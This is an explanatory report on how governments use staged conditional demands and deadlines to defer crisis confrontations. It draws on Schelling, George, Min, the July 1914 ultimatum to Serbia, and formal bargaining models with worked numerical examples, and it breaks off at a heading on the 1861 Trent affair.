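# Staged conditional demands: how states use conditions and deadlines to put off a crisis confrontation

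## What a staged demand is, and why a state might want a refusal

A *staged conditional demand* is a demand that one government makes on another in a diplomatic crisis, split into conditions that each have their own time limit or test. What the demanding government does next depends on the reply to the last condition. Governments have ordinary reasons for using such a demand, for instance that a large concession may be easier to get in pieces. They can also use it to put off a decision about force, and for that purpose a refusal may work as well as an acceptance, or better.

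Suppose a northern state wants its southern neighbour to abandon a line of forts on a disputed river. The northern army needs five weeks to assemble, and the cabinet cannot agree on whether the forts are worth a war. The foreign minister sends a note asking the neighbour to admit inspectors within ten days. If the neighbour refuses, the northern state will ask its allies for a trade embargo and give the garrisons another thirty days to leave. Only after that will it consider force. The neighbour has turned inspectors away twice before, and the minister correctly expects it to do so again. The refusal leads to an embargo request and a new deadline, so the cabinet does not have to choose between war and backing down that week. Forty days after the note, the northern army is ready, but the southern state has used the same time to strengthen its forts.

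The minister obtained *deferral*, which means postponing the choice between using force and backing down, without settling the dispute. The request for inspectors was a *demand expected to be refused*, one whose maker thinks refusal likely and values something other than acceptance, such as time, support or a pretext. Staging and expecting a refusal often go together, but a government can also stage a demand and hope for acceptance at every step, or make a single, unstaged demand that it wants the other side to reject. A note written to be refused looks the same from outside as one that merely asks for too much, so any claim about intention has to rest on sources such as cabinet minutes and private letters.

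### Threats and their deadlines

A demand backed by a threat is a form of *compellence*, which means using a threat to make another party do something or stop doing it, rather than to deter it from starting. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling gave it this name in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He thought compellence differs from deterrence mainly in timing and in who has to move first. A state that deters sets up its threat and waits, preferably forever, and the other side chooses when any clash occurs. A state that compels has to act first and set a deadline for the other side to give way. Schelling argued that without a deadline, the threat is only a posture.

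Schelling described two ways a deadline can fail: "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." A garrison given one hour to evacuate a province cannot obey even if its commander wants to, while one given a year can wait to see whether the threatening state loses interest. The timing of the threat also has to fit the timing of the demand. In Schelling's example, it makes no sense to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. A demand can also carry a time limit without naming a date. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they withdrew. The army's dwindling stocks limited how long the troops could stay, and they left.

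Schelling was writing about threats that are meant to work, but the reverse of his rule also describes how to get deferral. A government that wants a refusal can set a time limit too short to meet, and one that wants to wait can set a long one, or several in a row. But each deadline that passes without consequence makes the next one less believable.

Staging also creates a difficulty that Schelling discussed under the heading of assurances. A threat gives the other side a choice only if complying averts the punishment. "Move back a mile or I shoot" therefore implies a promise not to ask for a second mile afterwards, which is hard to prove in advance. A staged demand makes that promise even harder to believe, because the target knows or suspects that more conditions are coming. Jack Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, gives the well-known example of Hitler, who made a series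 of limited demands between the Rhineland crisis and the invasion of Poland. Each carried an explicit or implied ultimatum, and Hitler accompanied some of them with assurances that this demand was the last.

### Ultimatum, "try and see", and the slow screw

Some compellent demands lack a deadline or even an explicit threat. The political scientist Alexander George classified compellent demands by how much the demanding state makes explicit, and *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George and Simons, 1994) contains the fullest version of his scheme. The starkest form is the *ultimatum*, which combines a specific demand, a time limit, and a threat of what follows if the other side does not comply. George used the term "tacit ultimatum" for cases where one of those elements is implied instead of stated.

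The "try-and-see" approach is at the weak end, and Levy summarises it as a demand without an explicit threat or time limit. The coercing state takes one step and waits to see its effect before deciding on another. George's example was American policy in Bosnia in early 1993, when the Clinton administration demanded access for humanitarian aid and acceptance of a peace plan but only alluded to air power. George placed the "gradual turning of the screw" between the two. The state announces at the outset that it will increase the pressure, then does so bit by bit, without setting an urgent deadline or threatening to jump to decisive military action.

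A staged conditional demand fits none of these variants exactly. It sets deadlines, like an ultimatum, but when one passes, the usual result is another condition or a somewhat heavier penalty, which is closer to the gradual turning of the screw. This mixture probably makes it useful for deferral, because the government can look firm at each stage while the use of force stays one stage away. George and Simons warned that policy makers drift between the variants, sometimes without meaning to. Over Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations Security Council began by tightening sanctions and switched in late November to an ultimatum with a date, 15 January 1991. The meaning of that date was ambiguous at first. George and Simons describe it as the point at which a game of chicken would begin, and it became a deadline for compliance only as it drew closer.

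They also list four ways in which an ultimatum can go wrong. The opponent may reject it as a bluff or because accepting would be humiliating, and in both cases the demanding state must decide whether to carry out its threat. The opponent may believe the threat and strike first. Or it may accept in part, with qualifications, which reduces the pressure on it without meeting the demand. In the weeks before 15 January, American officials feared that Saddam Hussein would do this by announcing a partial withdrawal, and well-informed journalists called it the administration's "nightmare scenario".

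The list assumes a state that wants compliance. A state that wants a refusal is aiming for the first two items on it. For that state, partial acceptance is the worst outcome except for full acceptance, because it brings neither a settlement nor a clear refusal.

### Talks with some other purpose

Scholars have long observed that governments negotiate for reasons other than reaching an agreement. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Fred Iklé used the term "side-effects" for the consequences of talks that have nothing to do with reaching a deal. Delay is one of the most obvious. Eric Min takes up the idea in *Words of War*, a study of wartime negotiations. He calls talks *sincere* when the parties want an agreement and *insincere* when at least one of them is using the talks for something else. He emphasises two such motives, deflecting blame and gaining time to regroup.

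Min's data cover 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. About a quarter of the negotiation rounds in those wars (49 of 189) led directly to the end of the fighting. Min does not treat the rest as bad faith, because he defines sincerity by what the parties wanted, and honest talks often fail. Talks without a settlement were common, which is consistent with their having side effects. But because the figures cover only wars already under way, they cannot show how often a government in a crisis short of war has asked for something hoping to be refused.

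A government that delays by asking to talk may look weak to its enemy and its own public, and Min thinks this explains why belligerents spent about 83 percent of war-days not negotiating. Making a demand it expects to be refused may partly avoid this problem. The government is still talking, but it is demanding something, and after the refusal it can say that it tried.

Labour lawyers call the same conduct *surface bargaining*, in which an employer or a union meets the other side and exchanges proposals with no intention of signing anything. The American National Labor Relations Act forbids this by obliging both sides to bargain in good faith. *Words of War* notes that this duty rules out conduct such as failing to meet at reasonable intervals, withholding relevant information and creating an impasse over irrelevant topics. Surface bargaining is difficult to prove because hard bargaining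 and failing to agree are both lawful, so American tribunals look at the whole course of the negotiations and at what people said and did away from the table. Historians of diplomacy have to work in much the same way, but without a tribunal, since few comparable rules bind states.

### The range of possible settlements

Bargaining theory defines more exactly what it means to ask for too much. In the standard model, which goes back to an article by the political scientist James Fearon, two states dispute something worth 1. D, the dissatisfied state, wants a bigger share, while S, the satisfied state, would rather leave things as they are. If they fight, D wins the whole thing with probability p. Fighting also reduces D's payoff by cD and S's by cS, measured on the same scale.

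Each side's *war payoff* is what it expects to gain from fighting, minus its costs. D's is p − cD, so D will not accept a smaller share. S's is 1 − p − cS, so S will not give D more than p + cS. Any share for D within [p − cD, p + cS], the *bargaining range*, is therefore at least as good as war for both sides. The range's width is cD + cS, the total cost they avoid by not fighting.

In the example of the forts on the river, the northern state is D. It would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.10 and its neighbour's by 0.15. Its war payoff is therefore 0.50 and the neighbour's is 0.4 − 0.15, or 0.25, so the bargaining range runs from 0.50 to 0.75. The neighbour should agree to a demand of 0.70, which leaves it 0.30, but will prefer fighting to accepting a demand of 0.90, which would leave it only 0.10.

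A demand above the top of the range is the clearest example of a demand that a state expects to be refused. In practice neither side knows these numbers, and a refusal does not prove that the demand lay outside the range. The neighbour might turn down 0.70 because it underestimates the northern army, or because it does not believe the threat.

The model also suggests why a state might want a refusal. Negotiation scholars use the term *reversion outcome* for the situation a party falls back on when talks fail, and Min's main argument in *Words of War* is that negotiating can itself change that outcome. Reinforcements that arrive over a few weeks may raise p. Allies who are persuaded to help in that time may lower cD, or raise cS by joining an embargo. Formal models of delay address whether the other side gains as much from the same weeks.

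### Time, support, pretext

These are different reasons for wanting a refusal, and the easiest way to distinguish them is to ask what would happen if the other side unexpectedly accepted the demand.

A government that wants time can usually accept a yes, because carrying out an agreement also takes time and the government may get what it asked for. Min's clearest example of stalling comes from the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. Delegates met at Minsk in August 1920. A Polish offensive at Warsaw had begun the day before the talks were scheduled to open, and both governments wanted to see how the battle went. According to *Words of War*, each retreated from its earlier positions and set harsher preconditions that it expected the other to reject. The talks collapsed within a week. Poland won the battle, and the two sides signed a peace protocol that October.

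A state may also choose pressure over war because it needs more time to prepare. George and Simons say the Bush administration turned to coercive diplomacy after Iraq invaded Kuwait because at first it had neither the political support nor the military readiness to use force.

A state that stages a demand to win support is also addressing an audience other than the government that receives it. In the autumn of 1948, while Israel was winning the first Arab-Israeli war, its delegation at the United Nations helped to draft a Security Council resolution that called on all sides to return to earlier lines and negotiate a peace. Israel stood to lose ground if everyone complied, so Arab acceptance would have been awkward, though hardly a disaster. According to Min, Israeli diplomats expected the Arab states to reject the resolution, and they did. International criticism shifted to the Arab side,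 while Israeli forces kept advancing in the Negev.

A government that has already decided to use force and wants a pretext needs its demand to be refused. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow called this pattern a "justification of hostility crisis". Min's *Words of War* reports Lebow's argument that the leader makes an offer that is not openly outrageous but that the adversary is bound to reject, which makes the adversary look like the aggressor. Seeking a pretext is hard to distinguish from seeking support, since a pretext is itself a bid for support. The difference is whether the government had decided to fight before it made the demand.

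It is often hard to establish whether a state wanted its demand refused. In February 1932 Japanese commanders gave the mayor of Shanghai two days to accept their terms. The British minister, Sir Miles Lampson, thought the terms so arrogant that nobody could have expected the Chinese to agree. The mayor refused, and Japanese troops who had landed on the day of the ultimatum renewed the attack. The ultimatum may well have been a pretext, but Lampson was an outsider judging its tone. Fuller records survive for the Anglo-French ultimatum to Egypt in 1956 and Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in 1914.

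### Vienna, July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. On 7 July the monarchy's senior ministers met in Vienna under the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold. The minutes record that everyone present except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, considered a purely diplomatic success worthless, even if it humiliated Serbia. The ministers wanted demands so severe that Serbia would almost certainly refuse them, which would open the way to military action.

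Tisza argued for terms that were hard but possible to meet. He won the ministers' agreement to put concrete demands to Serbia first, to send an ultimatum only if Serbia refused, and to mobilise only after that. This plan was a staged conditional demand, and it might have given other governments time to mediate if the ministers had kept to it. But Tisza dropped his opposition the following week, and on 19 July the ministers approved a single note with a 48-hour limit.

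Baron Giesl, the Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade, delivered the note at six in the evening on 23 July. The delivery was timed so that the French president would be leaving St Petersburg and could not easily agree on a response with his Russian hosts. The note contained ten numbered demands. The two that caused the most trouble would have brought Austro-Hungarian officials into Serbia to help suppress subversive movements and to take part in the judicial inquiry into the murder plot. The note did not threaten war. Berchtold had his ambassador explain in London that it was not an ultimatum but a step with a time limit, and that Austria-Hungary would break off relations and begin military preparations if Serbia did not comply. In George's terms this was a tacit ultimatum, and every government in Europe understood the threat.

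Russia asked for more time, and Britain supported the request. Berchtold received the request on 25 July and refused it by telegraph. He replied that Serbia could still avoid war after the deadline, but only by accepting every demand and paying for Austria-Hungary's military preparations.

This refusal is good evidence of motive, because a government trying to gain time has no reason to turn down an extension. Austria-Hungary could even have used the extra days for military preparation, since its chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, did not expect to begin operations until about 12 August. But an extension would also have given the other powers time to mediate, and mediation might have produced the diplomatic success that the ministers had already rejected.

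The Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić, handed Giesl his government's reply minutes before the deadline. Serbia had ordered mobilisation that afternoon, so it did not count on the reply being enough. It accepted several demands, hedged on others, and refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the judicial inquiry, which it said would violate the Serbian constitution and criminal procedure. It offered to refer any remaining disagreement to the international tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers. This was the partial acceptance that George and Simons list as a risk. Berchtold's government had prepared for it by ordering Giesl to break off relations over anything less than unconditional acceptance, and he was on a train out of Belgrade within the hour.

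The reply did weaken Vienna's case for war. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, read it on the morning of 28 July and noted that it removed every reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day.

In *Ultimatums, bargaining, and the duty to preserve alternatives to war*, Thomas Dolan (2022) argues that an ultimatum can cause a war by removing the alternatives to it, so a state should have to justify one as it would an attack, by just cause, necessity and proportionality. He argues that the recipient has a similar duty and may not reject a just demand merely because it came with a threat. The Austro-Hungarian note clearly fails the test of necessity, because the minutes of 7 July show that the ministers had ruled out in advance the peaceful outcome their demands were supposed to offer.

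Dolan also names NATO's 1999 demand that Serbia accept the Rambouillet agreement on Kosovo. Critics have called the demand a pretext for bombing because an annex would have given NATO personnel free passage through all of Yugoslavia. Defenders answer that the annex was routine language for a peacekeeping force and open to negotiation, and that Belgrade's real objection was to having NATO troops in Kosovo at all.

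## When bargaining theory says delay can help

In the simplest formal model of a crisis, neither state can delay. One state makes a single offer, and the other accepts it or goes to war. James Fearon used this take-it-or-leave-it model in a 1995 article to explain how two governments that both dislike war can still end up fighting. Most models that allow delay are modified versions of this one.

### A single offer

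The example again uses S, the satisfied state, and D, the dissatisfied state. Each would win a war with probability 0.5. War costs S 0.1, so its war payoff is 0.40. S does not know what war would cost D. A resolved D has a cost of 0.05 and a war payoff of 0.45, while an unresolved D has a cost of 0.25 and a war payoff of 0.25.

Only two offers make sense for S. If it offers D a share of 0.45, D accepts whatever its type, and S keeps 0.55 for certain. If it offers 0.25, only an unresolved D accepts. S then keeps 0.75 if D is unresolved and gets a war worth 0.40 if D is resolved. With s as the probability that D is resolved, the low offer is worth

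0.75(1 − s) + 0.40s = 0.75 − 0.35s

to S. This is more than 0.55 as long as s is below 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. A government that puts the chance of a resolved opponent at 30 percent expects 0.645 from the low offer, so it makes that offer and runs a 30 percent risk of war, although it knows that 0.45 would have kept the peace. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, give the general formula for the cutoff, which here is (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.25 + 0.1).

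In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser makes the threatening state the proposer and asks how much it should demand from a target that already holds the disputed good. Larger demands bring larger gains but a higher risk of war. In this model, threats succeed more often against targets that the threatening state believes are resolved, because it demands less from them. Likewise, in the example, if S thinks D is resolved with probability 0.5, it risks the low offer and gets a war half the time. If the probability is 0.7, S makes the high offer and there is no war.

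Sechser's main illustration is Soviet pressure on Finland in the autumn of 1939. Stalin wanted islands, port rights and a naval base to protect Leningrad, but did not know how much the Finns would give up to avoid a war. His negotiators pointed at a map and asked whether Finland might part with this island or that one, but the Finns refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. It won more territory than it had demanded, but perhaps 127,000 Soviets died.

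Those negotiations went on for months, with offers from both sides. Sechser acknowledges that a model without counteroffers leaves out this bargaining, and the omission is serious for a report on deferral.

### Refusing now to settle later

Robert Powell had already built a model that allowed unlimited offers and counteroffers, and found that D either accepted the first offer or went to war, never making a counteroffer. Leventoğlu and Tarar traced this result to a technical feature of his model, which let a state start a war only in a period when the other side was making the offer. S could therefore turn down any counteroffer without risking war in that period, so D gained nothing by making one. The result changed when they let either state fight in any period.

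Suppose that D holds 0.1 of the prize today and that both states go on receiving their current shares until they settle or fight. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one, so a patient state has a δ close to 1. If S makes a low offer, a resolved D can fight at once for 0.45. Or it can refuse, live with 0.1 for one more period, and then demand 0.6. S will accept that demand because it leaves S with 0.4, exactly its war payoff. On average, waiting is worth

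(1 − δ) × 0.1 + δ × 0.6

to D, which is more than 0.45 once δ is above 0.7. An unresolved D has less to gain from fighting and will wait if δ is above 0.3. If D is patient enough, then, a low offer leads to a counteroffer and a settlement, and the risk of war is zero.

Whether S delays depends on how patient it is compared with D. If D's δ is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.55 to it, so it would accept 0.55 today. An S that is at least as patient as D makes that offer, and the crisis ends in the first period. A less patient S prefers to make an offer that it knows D will refuse. It keeps its 0.9 share of the prize for another period and then settles for 0.4. For an S with a δ of 0.8, this is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, compared with 0.45 from settling at once. The low offer works like a demand that is expected to be refused, since S gains time but ends up with a worse agreement.

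The theory does not guarantee this peaceful ending, because with the same numbers there is also an equilibrium in which a resolved D fights as soon as it receives a low offer. Leventoğlu and Tarar consider this equilibrium less plausible when D is very patient, because D would have to expect none of the gains from avoiding war in the next period. Their argument depends on which expectations are reasonable, and governments in a crisis may have different ones.

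Some cases support the theory, including the Agadir crisis of 1911. After Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco, the German foreign minister demanded all of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate in Morocco. After a series of offers and counteroffers, Germany settled for considerably less, and the crisis ended without fighting.

### What makes a state impatient

Leventoğlu and Tarar name several things that can make states impatient. An agreement next year is worth little to a leader who expects to lose office soon. Slow communications lengthen the wait for a counteroffer. If the opponent is mobilising or finding allies during the talks, a state may want to strike before it is too late, although Leventoğlu and Tarar leave this possibility out of their equations. A leader who takes a public stand to be believed may come to prefer war to backing down.

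They suggest that mediators could help by shortening the time between rounds, since a state values an agreement next week more than one next year.

Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, is sceptical about all of this and sees no evidence that patience is often a main cause of outcomes in international politics. He thinks diplomats who are anxious about delay usually worry about what somebody else will do in the meantime. If he is right, the most important item on the list is mobilisation, which the formal model leaves out.

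### Every bargain as an ultimatum

Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider a large class of bargaining games, which can include offers in any order, retractions and side conversations, and show that a single take-it-or-leave-it offer could have produced the same risk of war and the same settlement terms.

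The numbers from the single-offer example illustrate their reasoning. Suppose a long conference would end with 0.45 for a resolved D and 0.25 for an unresolved one. An unresolved D would then act like a resolved one throughout and also get 0.45. So all types that settle must get the same terms, and any type that could do better by fighting will fight. S could have offered those terms on the first day, and the same types would have accepted. A state free to choose the procedure therefore cannot do better than an ultimatum, though other procedures may do equally well.

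The equivalence requires that one side has private information about its strength, that the players do not randomise, and that chance plays no part after determining that side's type. Most importantly, it requires that nothing that happens in the negotiations can change either side's war payoff.

Fey and Kenkel also extend the result to talks that take time, as long as delay reduces the value of what the parties eventually get. A state that is going to fight would rather do so in the first round, before its payoff shrinks. Once nobody expects a later war, there is no reason to delay an agreement either. S also gains nothing by saving a better offer for later, because if D expected one, every type of D would refuse the first offer and wait.

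Delay can return if D cannot start the war itself. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, analyse a two-round game in which S decides, after a refusal, whether to fight or make a second offer. With the same costs, a δ of 0.9 and a 30 percent chance that D is resolved, S first offers 0.225. An unresolved D accepts about 68 percent of the time and otherwise waits for the second offer, which is 0.25. A resolved D refuses both offers and fights. After the first refusal, S's estimate that it faces a resolved opponent rises from 30 to 57 percent, but it still makes the tough second offer. The risk of war remains 30 percent, but the war comes one round later. In the paper's version of the game where D can start the war in the first round, the delay disappears and the outcome is the same as with a single ultimatum.

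### Ultimata and war, 1918 to 2007

Historians and political scientists have often regarded ultimata as dangerous. Paul Gordon Lauren argued in 1972 that they raise tension and leave less room for bargaining. Fey and Kenkel tested this idea on 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007, excluding those between states already at war with each other. They defined an ultimatum much as George did, but required an open or implied threat of force.

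Full-scale war followed in 8 of the 62 crises with ultimata (13 percent) and 49 of the 344 without (14 percent). A logistic regression on 400 crises, controlling for major-power involvement, differences in power, distance and other factors, gave a coefficient for ultimata of −0.62, with a standard error of 0.45 and a p-value of 0.17. A negative coefficient means less war, but the estimate is not statistically significant.

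The 95 percent interval around that coefficient is wide, running from a cut of more than three quarters in the odds of war to an increase of about 30 percent. Fey and Kenkel concede that they cannot rule out a meaningful effect in either direction. They also compared how satisfied the parties were with the result, as a rough proxy for the terms of settlement, and found no significant difference (−0.24 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.21).

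Their explanation is that governments choose the procedure that suits them. If an ultimatum and a long negotiation are equally good choices, crises with and without ultimata should end in war about equally often. The data fit this account, but a null result based on eight wars would fit many others. For example, governments might issue ultimata mainly to opponents they expect to give way, which could hide a real danger in using them. The data also cannot show whether staging works, because a crisis with five ultimata is counted the same as a crisis with one.

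### What happens while the states wait

The two theoretical papers disagree less than they seem to. Fey and Kenkel point out that they differ in what the states receive before they settle. In Fey and Kenkel's multi-round games, the states receive nothing until then, so each round of delay wastes part of the prize. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's game, S receives its 0.9 and D its 0.1 while they wait, so delay wastes nothing.

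This means delay can give the two states more in total than any immediate settlement. In the earlier example, the impatient S valued the refused offer and later settlement at 0.50, and the patient D valued them at 0.55. The total is 1.05, more than any immediate division of a prize worth 1 can provide. The extra 0.05 exists because S cares more about the present and D more about the future. Both therefore gain if S keeps the larger share now and D receives it later, a trade that a single ultimatum cannot arrange.

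In many crises short of war, someone keeps benefiting from the status quo until the parties agree on something else. A garrison stays in its forts, for example, or a government keeps a province. Leventoğlu and Tarar's assumption therefore seems to fit these crises better, while a blockade that hurts both sides every week looks more like the wasteful delay in the other paper.

However, both papers hold war payoffs fixed, and much of the case for staging depends on changing them through reinforcements or new allies. Fey and Kenkel deliberately exclude such cases because a long negotiation is hard to compare with an ultimatum if the negotiation changes the war that follows. Their theorem therefore does not show that staging is useless when war payoffs can change.

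Even the peaceful examples can involve a change of this kind. Leventoğlu and Tarar cite the six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, which began in 2003 and produced an agreement in February 2007. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, before the agreement.

### When one side is getting weaker

In the example of the northern state and the forts on the river, the state's war payoff is 0.50 once its army has assembled. If it would win with probability only 0.4 instead of 0.6 with half an army, its war payoff today would be 0.30. Deferring the confrontation for five weeks would then raise its expected payoff from war by 0.20.

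The southern neighbour loses as much from the delay as the north gains. Its war payoff is 0.45 if it fights this week and 0.25 if it waits until the northern army is ready. If its government can see the troop trains, it has a reason to attack before the ten-day deadline for admitting inspectors. In the original story, it could strengthen its forts during the same period, which would have made waiting more attractive.

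This is an example of a *commitment problem*, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once its power has grown. The condition for war is short enough to derive here. A declining state would win a war today with probability p1 and a war next period with the lower probability p2. War costs it c. If it fights now, it gets

p1 − c.

If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state has no reason to leave it more than its new war payoff, p2 − c. The present period has a weight of 1 − δ and everything after it a weight of δ, so the most that waiting can be worth is

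(1 − δ) + δ(p2 − c).

The declining state therefore fights now if

p1 − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p2 − c).

Suppose p1 is 0.7, c is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. Fighting now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the declining state. If its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.3, waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so it attacks. If its chance is about to fall only to 0.68, waiting can be worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.622, which is more than 0.6, so peace is possible.

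In the first case both sides would prefer a different arrangement. If the rising state also loses 0.1 by fighting, a war today is worth 0.2 to it. It would be better off letting the declining state keep 0.6 of the prize forever, which would leave it with 0.4. But next period the rising state will be able to offer just 0.2 and have it accepted. The declining state knows this, so it does not believe a promise of 0.6 forever.

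Even in the peaceful case, the declining state needs something in return for waiting. With p2 at 0.68, it must receive at least 0.78 of the prize in the current period to do as well as it would by fighting, although a war today is worth only 0.60 to it. A stage that only sets a date for the next meeting may therefore offer too little, and the rising state may have to make a concession to get through that stage.

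The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. The table gives the same calculation for a few more cases, in all of which the declining state wins today with probability 0.7.

| Chance of winning next period | δ | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.28 | Fight |
| 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.622 | Wait |
| 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.604 | Wait |
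| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.564 | Fight |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Indifferent |

A drop of 0.04 per period is just tolerable when δ is 0.9, so a state could decline from 0.7 to 0.3 over ten such periods without having a reason to attack. If the whole decline instead takes place within one period, which the rising state divides into ten short stages, δ is about 0.99 per stage and the same drop of 0.04 leads to war. This is because the declining state loses as much strength in each stage as it did in each full period, but has only about a tenth of the time to enjoy any concession. A rapid shift in power becomes safer only if it slows down or the declining state can recover some of its strength, and adding deadlines does neither.

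Patience kept the peace in the model of counteroffers because a patient state expected a better deal later, but here a patient state attacks because it gives more weight to a future in which it will be weak. With p2 at 0.3, a state with a δ of 0.9 fights, while one with a δ below 0.5 accepts what it can get now. A mediator who persuades both governments to think about the long term could make this kind of crisis worse.

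A stage therefore holds only while both sides prefer waiting to fighting now. The side that is getting stronger will normally agree to wait, so whether the stage holds usually depends on the declining side, as it did with Japan in 1941. That side's decision depends on what its government believes, and if the government overestimates how fast the state is declining, it may attack during a stage when waiting would have been safe.

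### What a demand or a delay reveals

The states in these models also learn about each other, and a staged demand gives them more occasions to do so.

One of these is the size of the demand. In February 1991 the United States told Iraq to leave Kuwait City within two days and the whole of Kuwait within seven, or face a ground offensive. Iraq had already offered to leave the city in four days and the country in 21. The difference mattered because the Iraqi army could not have taken its equipment on the American timetable. According to Trager, the Iraqis could infer from the shorter deadline that the United States was ready to fight for a faster withdrawal. A government willing to accept 21 days would have had little reason to risk losing that offer by demanding seven.

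Trager shows that this inference is sound only under two conditions. A larger demand must be less likely to succeed even if the target believes the threat behind it. Both sides must also share the gains from avoiding war, so that a state that admits it would compromise does not lose all of those gains to the other side. Suppose a threatening state that would never fight values a full concession at 0.8, half a concession at 0.5 and none at 0.2. It thinks the target will concede everything with probability 0.1, and at least half with probability 0.7. If it demands everything, it expects 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. If it demands half, it expects 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. It therefore demands half, so the target has more reason to believe another state that demands everything. If the chance of a full concession were 0.5, this state would demand everything too, and the target could learn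 much less from the demand.

The argument assumes that the threatening state wants to keep the chance of a compromise. A government that wants time may prefer to lose it, so it can make a large demand without being ready to fight for it. A target that suspects this motive should learn less from the size of the demand, and may also doubt later threats.

Accepting a demand also reveals something about the target, which gives it a reason to fear Schelling's second mile. Fey and colleagues examined this fear in a version of their model where the proposer can take back an offer after the other side accepts it. The proposer never does so in equilibrium, because its original offer already left an unresolved opponent with no more than it would get from war, so there was nothing more to extract. A staged demand that begins small leaves much more to ask for, so the result is less reassuring in that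 case. In one equilibrium they describe, both types of opponent refuse unusually generous offers because they expect the proposer to withdraw them once accepted.

A government that lets one deadline after another pass also reveals information. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) studies negotiators who get repeated chances to take a dispute to a third party, such as a court. The opponent does not know whether a negotiator's case is good or bad. A negotiator with a good case never concedes, and it issues an ultimatum as soon as its evidence is ready, which happens at a random time. A negotiator with a bad case may concede, wait or bluff.

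These opportunities can hurt the side that has them, because every week without an ultimatum is evidence that its case may be bad. In a simplified example, suppose the opponent initially thinks there is an even chance that the case is good. A negotiator with a good case acts in any given week with probability 0.5, and one with a bad case never acts. After three quiet weeks, the opponent puts the chance of a good case at one in nine. In the full model, negotiators with a bad case sometimes act too, and if the opponent expects them to act more often than those with a good case, silence improves a reputation. When chances to act come very often, however, the damaging effect of silence is stronger, and the side that has them does worse. If both sides get such chances often enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever builds a reputation and the talks last forever.

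The comparison with interstate crises is loose. The court in this model can see who has the better case, whereas the side with the worse case may win a war. Ekmekci and Zhang mention war as a possible interpretation, but they looked for evidence in baseball and ice hockey salary arbitration. Still, their result helps explain why a government that extends its own deadlines is harder to believe, particularly if everyone knows it could have acted.

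Waiting can also make a state more credible. Heifetz and Segev (2002), in *Escalation and Delay in Long International Conflicts*, consider enemies that suffer for as long as their conflict continues. A state with a lot to gain from peace will not want to wait long for it, so a state that does wait proves that it has less to gain and will not give up much more. In their basic model, a state whose gain from peace is P, on a scale from 0 to 1, waits for a time of

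−(1/r) ln P

before it makes a serious offer, where r is the rate at which it discounts the future. If r is 10 percent a year, a state with a gain of 0.9 waits for about one year and a state with a gain of 0.5 for about seven. A state with nothing to gain never makes an offer.

When an offer comes too early, the other side concludes that the proposer is desperate and would give up more. Heifetz and Segev apply this to Egypt's peace proposal to Israel in February 1971. Israel distrusted the proposal and rejected it, but in 1979, after the war of 1973, it signed a treaty that returned all of Sinai on the same terms. Heifetz and Segev argue that the war sped up the agreement by making the conflict more painful for both sides, which increased the gains from peace and shortened the wait needed to prove toughness. Escalation is still risky in their model, because if the opponent turns out to be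 tough, the state that escalated may suffer for a long time and accept terms it would have refused at the start.

Delay works as a signal here only because waiting hurts the government that delays. A government that sets a condition, waits for the refusal without hardship and then sets another has shown very little about how much it would endure.

### Public and private deadlines

Governments can make backing down from a threat less attractive by making the threat in public. An *audience cost* is the political harm a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for making a public threat and then backing down. The idea in this form comes from a 1994 article by Fearon. Suppose a leader's payoff is 0.30 from backing down and 0.25 from fighting. If the threat was private, the leader backs down. If it was public and voters or allies would punish a retreat by 0.10, backing down is worth only 0.20, and the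 leader prefers to fight.

Accepting such a cost makes a leader more believable, and the opponent may give way. But if the opponent does not, both sides may be locked into their positions. Leventoğlu and Tarar list such lock-in among the ways uncertainty can lead to war even where patient bargaining would have produced a settlement.

Shuhei Kurizaki argued in 2007 that private threats can work too, because the target has an audience of its own and may find it easier to give way if nobody knows it was threatened. In Trager's cautious summary, a private threat can leave the target thinking there is at least some chance the threat is genuine.

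A government that wants deferral faces a trade-off between private and public deadlines. It can extend a private deadline easily because few people know the deadline existed, but for the same reason the target has less cause to take it seriously. A public deadline is more credible, but the government then needs something to show its audience when the date passes without war. A staged demand can provide this, since moving on to the next condition looks less like a retreat than dropping the demand would. These models cannot determine how often a government can do this before its audience stops seeing a difference.

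## The Trent affair, 1861: a demand delivered in steps

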